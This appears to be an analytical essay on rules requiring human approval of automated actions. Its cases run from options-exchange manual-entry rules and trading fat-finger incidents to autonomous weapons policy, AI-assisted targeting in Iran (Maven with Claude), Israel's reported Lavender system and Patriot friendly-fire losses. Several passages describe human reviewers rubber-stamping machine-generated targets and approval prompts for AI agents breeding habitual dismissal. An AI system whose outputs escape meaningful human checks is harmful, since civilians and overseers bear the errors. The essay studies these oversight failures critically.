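Two options exchanges wrote the clearest rules requiring a person to enter an order. The International Securities Exchange (ISE), the first fully automated options exchange in the United States, included Rule 717(f) in its application to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC approved the application in February 2000. That month, the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), which still had a trading floor, proposed a similar rule, 6.8A, which the SEC approved on 12 September.

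Both rules protected market makers, the firms that continuously quote prices at which they will buy and sell. An option's value depends on the price of the underlying share, so a market maker has to change its quotes whenever the share price moves. Suppose a share trades at $50 and a market maker offers an option on it for $2.10. The share then rises 40 cents, making the option worth about $2.25. A customer whose computer reacts first can still buy at $2.10. Each contract normally covers 100 shares, so a customer who buys 50 contracts gains $750 at the market maker's expense. The market maker may be quoting dozens of options on the same share, and all those quotes go out of date at once.

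CBOE's market makers were particularly exposed because its Retail Automatic Execution System (RAES) filled small customer orders at the displayed price and assigned a market maker to take the other side. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000) describes the danger as the rapid entry of computer-generated orders meant to exploit temporary gaps between an option's price and the value of the underlying stock or index.

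Rule 6.8A prohibited CBOE's members from sending certain orders into its electronic routing system if a computer had created and communicated them "without manual input". A person could supply that input by typing the order's terms into a screen or by manually selecting a displayed order to trade against. A customer who typed an order into a broker's website also met the requirement, even though the broker's system then forwarded the order automatically.

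The prohibition covered only orders that RAES could fill at the moment they were sent. Such an order had to be small enough for RAES, have no conditions that RAES could not handle, and be priced to trade immediately. (Some orders also qualified because RAES would match a slightly better price on another exchange.) A program could therefore send a bid above the best current one but below the lowest asking price. That bid did not take a market maker's quote, and it gave other traders a better price.

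Even an order that Rule 6.8A kept out of the routing system could reach CBOE by a slower route. A customer could telephone it in or send it over a member firm's own network to a broker, who announced it on the trading floor. The order would still receive the displayed price or a better one, but it was the price displayed when the broker announced it. By then the market maker might well have updated the quote. ISE had no trading floor and so no slower route, and at first it exempted only limit orders that improved on its best price. (A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept.)

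CBOE told the SEC that its rules already gave public customers benefits such as priority for their orders, and that automated customers would have "a significant advantage over market makers" if they could also use the routing system. The SEC acknowledged that active customers' limit orders had been a valuable source of competition in the stock markets, but it approved the rule because CBOE's business model depended on market makers. Nothing in the SEC's order suggests that the person typing was supposed to consider whether a trade was sensible or check it for mistakes. Crootof and colleagues wrote that a regulator could use human approval to reduce fast traders' advantage, and CBOE and ISE had already used manual entry in much the same way.

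### The objections from Peterffy's firm

Twelve years after the typing machine, Peterffy's group of companies opposed ISE's rule. In *Interactive Brokers Comment on ISE Amendment*, the group's lawyer, Battan (1999), told the SEC that to the group's knowledge no other exchange had ever prohibited customers from creating and sending orders electronically. He predicted that the rule would encourage firms to add "artificial and potentially inaccurate manual steps" just to comply. The objection is serious because a person who copies a computer's order into a screen can mistype a price or quantity, and the manual step may give no one a reason to look for such errors.

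Battan also argued that the rule would be hard to enforce because, as online trading grew, brokers would struggle to tell whether a customer had typed an order or a program had produced it. The rule would presumably burden honest customers, while others could connect a program to the same website without telling the broker.

Battan's main complaint was about competition. He quoted ISE's explanation for the rule, a "fear that automatic order-generation systems will hit" market makers' quotes before the market makers' systems could react. He argued that market makers who were slow to update their prices should buy better systems, and that protecting them would leave everyone else paying wider spreads (the gaps between buying and selling prices). He correctly pointed out that ISE had offered one paragraph of justification and no data, though he gave no data on spreads himself. His employer made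 its money from electronic trading, so it had an obvious interest in the matter. He also predicted that other exchanges would copy the rule, and CBOE proposed its version less than three months later.

### Susquehanna's single keystroke

The SEC received only one comment on CBOE's proposal. Susquehanna Investment Group, a large options trading firm, strongly supported the rule but pointed out a way around it. Professional traders might have a computer generate the order and "a person enter a keystroke" to send it, so they could call the order manual. Susquehanna asked the SEC to make clear that the prohibition covered such orders.

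Two days before the approval, CBOE agreed in a telephone call with SEC staff that the practice could undermine the rule. It said it could address the problem by adding an official interpretation, which it would have to file with the SEC. The SEC approved the rule without one. When CBOE deleted Rule 6.8A in 2005, the rule still contained no interpretation about keystrokes.

The rule's wording made compliance hard to judge. A trader who manually selected a displayed order to trade against was complying, and might need only one click. In Susquehanna's example, the trader also presses one key, but the computer has already chosen the trade. An exchange cannot distinguish the two cases by counting keystrokes. It would have to know whether the trader or the computer picked the order, and the order it receives does not include that information. Twenty years later, the FCC's bureau faced a similar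 problem with click-to-text systems and considered only whether a person had dialled.

No published figures show how many traders used the keystroke method, or how much either rule reduced market makers' losses.

### Repeal in 2005

The Philadelphia Stock Exchange eliminated a similar restriction in October 2003, and ISE loosened Rule 717(f) in August 2004. According to International Securities Exchange's *Rule Change* (2004), members' computers could now generate market orders, which accept the best available price, and limit orders that had to trade immediately or be cancelled. A fast customer would use these kinds of order to take an outdated quote, so little of the original protection remained.

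CBOE filed to delete Rule 6.8A on 29 December 2004. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005), CBOE said its market makers had once lacked protection against a sudden influx of orders but could now manage their exposure "more quickly and efficiently". The International Securities Exchange (ISE) followed on 16 March 2005. The SEC's notice of that filing, also titled *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005), reports that ISE considered the rest of its rule unnecessary and noted that CBOE and Philadelphia had already dropped theirs. On 1 April, ISE's *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005) announced that no restrictions on electronically generated orders remained.

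Both exchanges had wanted to slow fast customers down until market makers could protect themselves, and both said that market makers now could. Neither said that manual entry had failed or mentioned any loss of human judgement. Competition between exchanges may also have mattered, since a customer with an automated system could take its business to an exchange that accepted its orders.

CBOE already had a more direct way to limit the pace of trading. In July 2004 it had begun letting options market makers send orders for automatic execution, provided nobody entered more than one order on the same side of the market in the same class of options within 15 seconds. Under that limit, one owner could send at most 1,560 buy orders in a class in a six-and-a-half-hour session, whether a person or a computer produced them. In the filing that deleted Rule 6.8A, CBOE extended the limit for nine months.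 It reported that average daily transactions from these orders in November 2004 were more than 300% above their earlier level. Faster ways of entering orders can weaken a requirement for manual input but not a 15-second limit, which the exchange can enforce from its own records.

### The 390-order test

Customers with professional equipment kept an advantage because exchanges still ranked public customers' orders ahead of market makers' orders at the same price. In 2009 ISE began counting orders to address this, and other exchanges followed. A rule of MIAX, another options exchange, defines a "Priority Customer" as someone who is not a broker or dealer and who places no more than 390 options orders a day on average over a calendar month (SEC, 2019).

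The trading day lasts six and a half hours, or 390 minutes, so the threshold amounts to one order per minute. Hardly anyone trading by hand for their own account would sustain that pace for a month. But the test applies however the customer produces the orders, so someone who types 400 a day loses priority, while someone whose program sends 300 a day keeps it. Because the test uses a monthly average, the limit for a month with 21 trading days is 8,190 orders, and a customer could send several thousand of them on one day and few on the others.

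A customer who exceeds the limit can keep trading, but without priority. The test is therefore milder than Rule 6.8A and better matched to CBOE's complaint in 2000 that automated customers enjoyed the privileges of ordinary investors. It is also easier to check, because the exchange can count orders. The rule counts all of an owner's accounts together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by splitting orders among them. The test does not stop a program from sending its 390 orders at the moments in the day when quotes are most out of date.

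MIAX used the same approach when it amended another rule in 2019. The rule had generally restricted members who were not market makers from continually posting orders to both buy and sell the same option. The amendment narrowed the restriction to Priority Customers' orders, because those orders ranked ahead of market makers' quotes.

### Automatic checks on every order

None of these rules was designed to catch mistakes. By the late 2000s, some brokers were letting customers' computers send orders to exchanges in the broker's name without checking them, a practice known as naked access. The SEC prohibited it in November 2010 by adopting Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule.

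The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block any order that would exceed a customer's preset credit limit. The controls must also reject orders whose price or size is outside appropriate limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself rather than leave them to the customer. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Nobody has to approve individual orders. People exercise judgement when they set the limits, and software then applies those limits to every order.

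On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, an American brokerage without adequate limits on its orders, made a mistake installing new software. Its system sent more than four million orders in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million. Before trading opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails referring to the error, but nobody acted on them. In 2013 Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule.

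The European Union's rules for algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, also require pre-trade controls. Under the directive known as MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically determines matters such as whether to place an order, or its timing, price or quantity, with "limited or no human intervention". Under an EU regulation of 2017, human intervention counts as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. This has nearly the opposite effect of the similar-sounding test that texting companies used to escape American autodialer law. Trading still counts as algorithmic if a trader presses a key to release an order and an algorithm then decides when to trade. The definition excludes systems that only pass orders to an exchange without deciding anything about them.

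A firm covered by the definition must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must also monitor its trading in real time and be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. The United Kingdom kept these requirements after leaving the EU, and its regulators applied them to Citigroup.

### Citigroup's order of 2 May 2022

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup Global Markets, Citigroup's London trading company, to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a global share index. A trader decided to offset part of the resulting risk by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The spreadsheet tool the desk usually used to work out such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order management system.

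The system had one field for the value of the basket in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created an order to sell 349 stocks worth $444 billion in total, more than 7,600 times the intended amount. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Final Notice* (2024) and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, reconstruct what happened next almost to the second.

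The trader did check the order. One field on the screen normally showed the value of the basket, which was the number of units multiplied by the price of the index. That morning the price data was missing, so the system used a price of minus one. The field showed minus 58 million, which looked right to someone selling $58 million of shares. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader looked only at this one.

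At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible at a time. Sixty-five reported hard blocks and 646 reported soft blocks, and a trader can override only the soft ones. The warning for a basket worth more than $100 million should have been the most useful, but it was at the bottom of the list, and because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The box offered "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose to override without scrolling down.

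A second confirmation box then correctly showed that the remaining 291 orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK. The first orders reached Citigroup's electronic trading system, CitiSmart, at 08:56:40, so the trader dealt with both boxes in at most 40 seconds. Reading the 711 warnings at two seconds each would have taken nearly 24 minutes.

Automatic controls stopped most of the basket, as the FCA's figures show:

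| What happened | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders before they reached CitiSmart | 58 | $248bn |
| CitiSmart rejected orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Controls in CitiSmart suspended orders after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6bn |

*The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, puts the share that automated systems blocked at 95%. That is correct by value, but it makes the controls look better than they were. The remaining 5% was still more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell. CitiSmart rejected seven orders for reasons unrelated to their size and suspended the 242 only after they had started trading.

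Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in 13 countries in about 14 minutes. The trader had chosen an algorithm that divides an order into small pieces and spreads them over the day, which helped limit the amount sold. An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

The staff who monitored for such events missed this one. The team that normally monitored internal orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. Its staff phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team sent an email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled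 the basket, and followed up four hours later.

The trader who had overridden hundreds of warnings found the mistake on a different screen. At 09:07 he or she opened the bank's risk system to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The trader expected a position of plus $1.075 billion but saw minus $800 million, growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30. The confirmation box had also shown one clear figure, but it appeared after the trader had checked the order and seen the expected number.

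The FCA fined the company £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million, each after a 30% reduction for settling. Although a person had entered the basket and clicked through two boxes, both regulators found breaches of their algorithmic trading rules. They expect firms to put controls on any system that can send instructions to a trading algorithm, even if people type the orders into it.

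### Hard blocks and dismissible warnings

Citigroup's London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Its New York desk had used one since May 2013, and the limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The FCA concluded that the same control in London would have cancelled the whole order before any of it reached CitiSmart. London did have a hard block on the value of each stock order within a basket, but its $2 billion limit was too high to be effective.

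A soft block stops an order until a person chooses to continue, so it is a small per-action rule. At Citigroup, a trader could dismiss every soft warning at once with one click, regardless of their number or seriousness. According to the PRA, a trader on the desk had closed a similar alert in November 2020 and sent an order with the wrong price limits. The trader indicated that traders frequently received the pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. People who see a box that often may stop reading it, and approval prompts for AI agents can produce the same habit. Citigroup's internal auditors had also reported in August 2020 that managers of a related London business did not monitor how often traders overrode soft blocks, so the bank was not using evidence that could have shown whether the warnings had any effect.

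Banks have good reason to let traders dismiss some warnings. Clients place very large orders, so a hard block low enough to stop every mistake would also stop legitimate trades. But a hard block at $4 billion would let through a basket 60 times larger than the trader intended, and the bank would then depend on somebody reading a warning. The FCA wrote that well-designed pop-ups let traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order, and the regulators did not ask Citigroup to abolish them. The FCA criticised the bank for combining every kind of alert in one list that traders did not have to read.

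Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added the $4 billion block in London and cut the limit for a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. It also added a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume. In CitiSmart, it lowered the threshold for suspending trading in a stock from a 15% price move after the order arrived back to 5%. Staff had raised the threshold in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. At 5%, the control would have suspended more of the erroneous orders.

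Hard blocks also need people to maintain them, and a block is little better than a warning if the traders it restrains can change it. The PRA found that between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum order value in a system for quoting prices about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it. The traders did not know they needed approval.

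Automatic controls can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off a check they believed duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug switched off several others with it, including the one that caught repeated orders. The fault went undetected until May, when a client's order in a single stock caused the bank to generate more than a million smaller orders, at about 600 a second. The bank's monitoring staff received no alert because the control that should have triggered it was off. The exchange spotted the abnormal orders, and Citigroup's technicians cancelled them by hand.

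## Human approval of weapons release

American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each shot. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgement well before a weapon fires, for instance by deciding where to use it, for how long and against what.

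The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is less strict than many people believe. Before the 2023 revision, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The phrase did appear soon afterwards, in the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, but only for decisions about using nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, told reporters that the 2023 text "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

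### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, meaning who identifies the particular object or group to attack.

| Type of weapon | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target, or a specific group of targets | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen ship |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Switches the weapon on, watches it and can stop an attack | A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles |
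| Autonomous without supervision | Switches the weapon on, after which it selects and attacks targets alone | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one |

The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can attack without further input. They keep firing unless the operator stops them, whereas a semi-autonomous weapon does not fire until its operator selects a target.

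Only the semi-autonomous category resembles a per-action rule, and only loosely. One selection can cover a flight of aircraft or a formation of tanks, though not a general class such as every tank of a certain model. Software may also find possible targets, suggest them to the operator and choose the moment to fire. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision, so an operator who clicks on a target suggested by a program has selected it, no matter how little thought they gave it. CBOE had the same difficulty with traders who pressed one key to send an order that a computer had chosen.

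Other governments and organisations make these distinctions differently. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap.

### Senior review

For most autonomous weapons, the directive puts the human decision at the design stage. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before troops can use it, this time with the under secretary for acquisition in place of the one for research and engineering. The officials verify, among other things, that the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended or, if it can't, stops or asks the operator for more input. Their approval covers a design, so troops can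 use the weapon any number of times. A substantial change to its algorithms, mission or targets requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks do not need it either, as long as they select equipment and not people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

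The Pentagon may soon change these rules. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that requires it to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* says the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) adds that the revised policy should ensure that the use of autonomous weapons respects the chain of command, and that commanders remain personally accountable for the memorandum's obligations.

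A week later Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how he would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quoted Gallego's warning that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and harm to civilians. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. It is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

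### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put much of the directive into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee finished its draft of the annual defence act on 10 June. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Pentagon has never clearly defined, and lists what a weapon needs to allow such judgement. Operators must be able to supervise the system, intervene or end an attack, and fall back on manual control. The system must also give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic it used to select targets.

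None of these provisions requires a person to approve each attack. The records may be more useful than the wording about judgement, because investigators could use them to see which bad targets reviewers stopped and which they let through. The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A separate Pentagon office would have to ensure that the weapons work in realistic conditions, although the year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The committee's draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

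The draft would also prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Unlike a bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore personally make the final decision from options that AI had prepared.

The House had passed its own version by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). Lobbying continued into the autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both armed services committees on 6 October, and the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong limits on military AI. Congress does not appear to have enacted a final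 text by early December, so the Senate committee's provisions may still change or be dropped.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The strictest American per-action rule is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or certain of its components. At least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorised.

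In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the codes in a launch order and then turn their keys together. The key switches are too far apart for one person to operate both. Normally, two officers in another control centre must also turn their keys before the missiles launch. If any of these officers refuses, their crew cannot send its launch command.

The two-person rule protects strongly against a rogue officer but gives almost no protection against a mistaken order from the president. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, nobody else has to agree, and the officers check only whether the order is genuine. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

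People have also skipped simpler checks on nuclear weapons. In August 2007 airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. The bomber carried missiles under both wings, and the crew member who inspected them checked only the wing with the unarmed ones. The bomber flew to Louisiana, and nobody realised for about 36 hours that the warheads had left their storage bunker.

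The military can assign several trained officers to each nuclear launch because it hopes never to carry one out. Conventional bombing involves far more decisions.

### Maven and the pace of strikes in Iran

The United States began an air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes.

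The military used the Maven Smart System, a program made by the software company Palantir, to choose many of these targets. Project Maven began in 2017 to sort through drone footage. The program now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data on one screen, where a commander can identify a target, pick a unit and weapon, and order the strike by clicking. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it replaced "eight or nine systems".

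In late 2024 Maven's makers added Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance, and that it can read damage reports after an attack and produce new lists within minutes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026) describes a more modest role for Claude in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, writing that it mainly scans and summarises documents and that Maven itself can suggest targets.

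Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions", and barred the company from military work. Anthropic wanted a limit that the Pentagon's directive does not contain.

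Officers were supposed to review every target before anyone ordered a strike. The pace of 340 targets a day does not by itself show that they did it badly, because 43 people working eight-hour shifts could spend an hour on each target. One person spending 20 seconds on each could also finish the list in under two hours. No published figures show how many reviewers there were, how long they took or how many targets they rejected. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon's mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded, which is a reason to doubt that each target got an hour.

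Directive 3000.09 probably does not settle how carefully the officers had to look. It excludes systems that are not weapons, and Maven is a program for choosing what to attack. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software leading to a strike should count as a weapon system. The Pentagon would then have to test and review the program that suggests the target as well as the missile that hits it.

### The school in Minab

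On the first morning of the campaign, three missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death counts differ. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children, Albergotti reports more than 150 deaths, and Klare reports over 170, mostly students. *When Intelligence Fails*, Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, counts at least 165 schoolchildren, teachers and parents. The Decoder's figure covers only children, so it may be consistent with the others.

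The building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 it became a separate school, with a fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies target data to American commanders, still labelled it as part of the base. According to Just Security, officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly used that label to create the strike coordinates without checking it against current images.

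One analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. The tool was not connected to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The main database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late.

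American procedure also includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone vetted the school.

Vetting might not have helped if reviewers had seen the same outdated information. They normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Albergotti explains that they would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite photos with old ones. Military lawyers also review targets, but Just Security points out that a lawyer working from the outdated label would not have found the mistake.

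Everyone in this chain could have examined the target carefully and still approved it, because the file described it as a naval building. Approvers cannot correct an error if they see nothing that reveals it, so adding more of them helps only if they have different information. Three reviewers who each independently miss half of the bad targets would together miss one in eight, but if all three rely on the same wrong label, they will all miss the same target. A hard block like those in Citigroup's trading systems might have been more effective here. For example, the targeting software could reject any fixed target without a recent image. The images of the school were reportedly seven years old.

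It is also unclear how much a single approval covered. After the first missile hit, the principal reportedly moved students into a prayer room and phoned their parents, and the second missile struck that room. Just Security asks whether officers knew the result of the first strike before releasing the other missiles, or whether all three followed a fixed plan. If they followed a fixed plan, nobody made a separate decision about the missile that hit the prayer room.

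### Whether AI caused the error

Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and blamed "human error in wartime". The people who spoke to Albergotti agreed. They said the base would have been on a list that analysts had built over decades, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They also thought AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search could have revealed the school.

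Critics are less sure. According to Klare, Central Command's preliminary assessment found that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he also writes that AI's role is unclear. Just Security says Maven may have taken over the old label and made it look like a new finding. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, worries more generally that automation bias will make approval of targets "a mere formality".

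The officials better explain where the error began, because the label was wrong years before anyone connected Claude to Maven. The critics may still be right about why it went uncorrected. If officers trusted the entry because it appeared in a sophisticated system, the software contributed even though people made the original mistake. The published evidence does not show whether this happened, so Minab is a better example of reviewers depending on bad data than of automation bias.

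Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A rule that a person must approve each target does little good if the military has too few people who know how to check targets.

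### Lavender and the 20-second check

In Gaza, the reported problem was how short the human check was. In April 2024 the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants. Early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. One said he added nothing but a stamp of approval.

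According to the same report, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Checking for a man's voice or name would catch the women among them, since the armed groups had few or no women, but it would miss any man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, no matter how long the check took.

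At 20 seconds each, one officer could have checked the whole list of 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. At an hour each, the work would have taken 37,000 hours. The 20-second check therefore placed almost no limit on how many people the army could approve for attack.

The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would comply with the law. The magazines relied on anonymous officers, and nobody outside the army can check the review times. But the two accounts may partly describe different things, since an army can require an independent examination that officers under pressure do not carry out. Timestamps helped show how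 long American judges spent on warrants, and similar records could settle much of this dispute if the army kept and released them.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Air defence crews have even less time, and their targets can be friendly aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

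A person decided to fire at the Tornado. The British inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The crew had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications equipment that might have let other units correct them. They believed they were defending themselves, and had learned in training to react quickly and trust the system.

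The F/A-18 shootdown was more automatic, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a history of autonomous weapons. The system displayed an incoming missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, and they fired without another command because the battery was in automatic mode. In both cases the machine had misidentified a friendly aircraft. Human approval did not prevent the error in the first case because the crew had little information besides the machine's classification.

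The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack. In the first 30 days of the Iraq war, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The danger of shooting at the wrong object was therefore much greater than the designers had assumed. The board recommended more operator control.

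### Approving each attack or setting limits in advance

Supporters of approval for each attack argue that the right decision depends on circumstances nobody can fully describe beforehand. The law of war supports this argument, because a building is a lawful target only if attacking it offers a military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time", and those who decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Approval also identifies someone who must answer for the result, and it can limit the number of attacks if each decision takes real work.

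In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues from his own mistake that a human should decide when to shoot. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, so he authorised his men to shoot. They wounded two of their fellow Rangers. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but he would not let it decide, because a soldier in a city must judge whether a child crouching by the road is playing, injured or planting a bomb.

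Ramos's story supports the accountability argument for human approval more strongly than the accuracy argument. He was experienced and well equipped, but he made the wrong decision because every source misled him in the same way. He limits his argument to close combat on the ground and accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there are fewer civilians and less clutter.

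Missile defence is the clearest case for setting limits in advance instead of requiring a person to approve each shot. Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile 25 kilometres away, travelling at 300 metres a second. The crew has 83 seconds before it hits. If eight missiles arrive together, an operator who must approve each shot has about ten seconds per missile, and less once the flight time of the ship's own missiles is counted. Requiring approval could then get the crew killed. People can still decide when to switch the system on, which area it defends and what kinds of object it may shoot at, and they can switch it off. The directive's exemption for defensive weapons follows this reasoning.

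The Patriot losses show the weakness of relying on limits set in advance, because those limits suited a different war. Someone has to oversee the system as a whole, notice when conditions have changed, and adjust the limits.

The speed of a missile attack is no reason to hurry approval of a strike on a fixed building, such as the school in Minab, which had been separate from the base for about ten years. Requiring approval also offers little protection if reviewers have only seconds to decide or see only one source. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval might not be enough for control over AI-enabled decisions, partly because AI leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

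### The UN talks

No treaty on autonomous weapons is in force. Governments have discussed one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reported in March that a growing number of states and campaign groups wanted international regulation or a ban.

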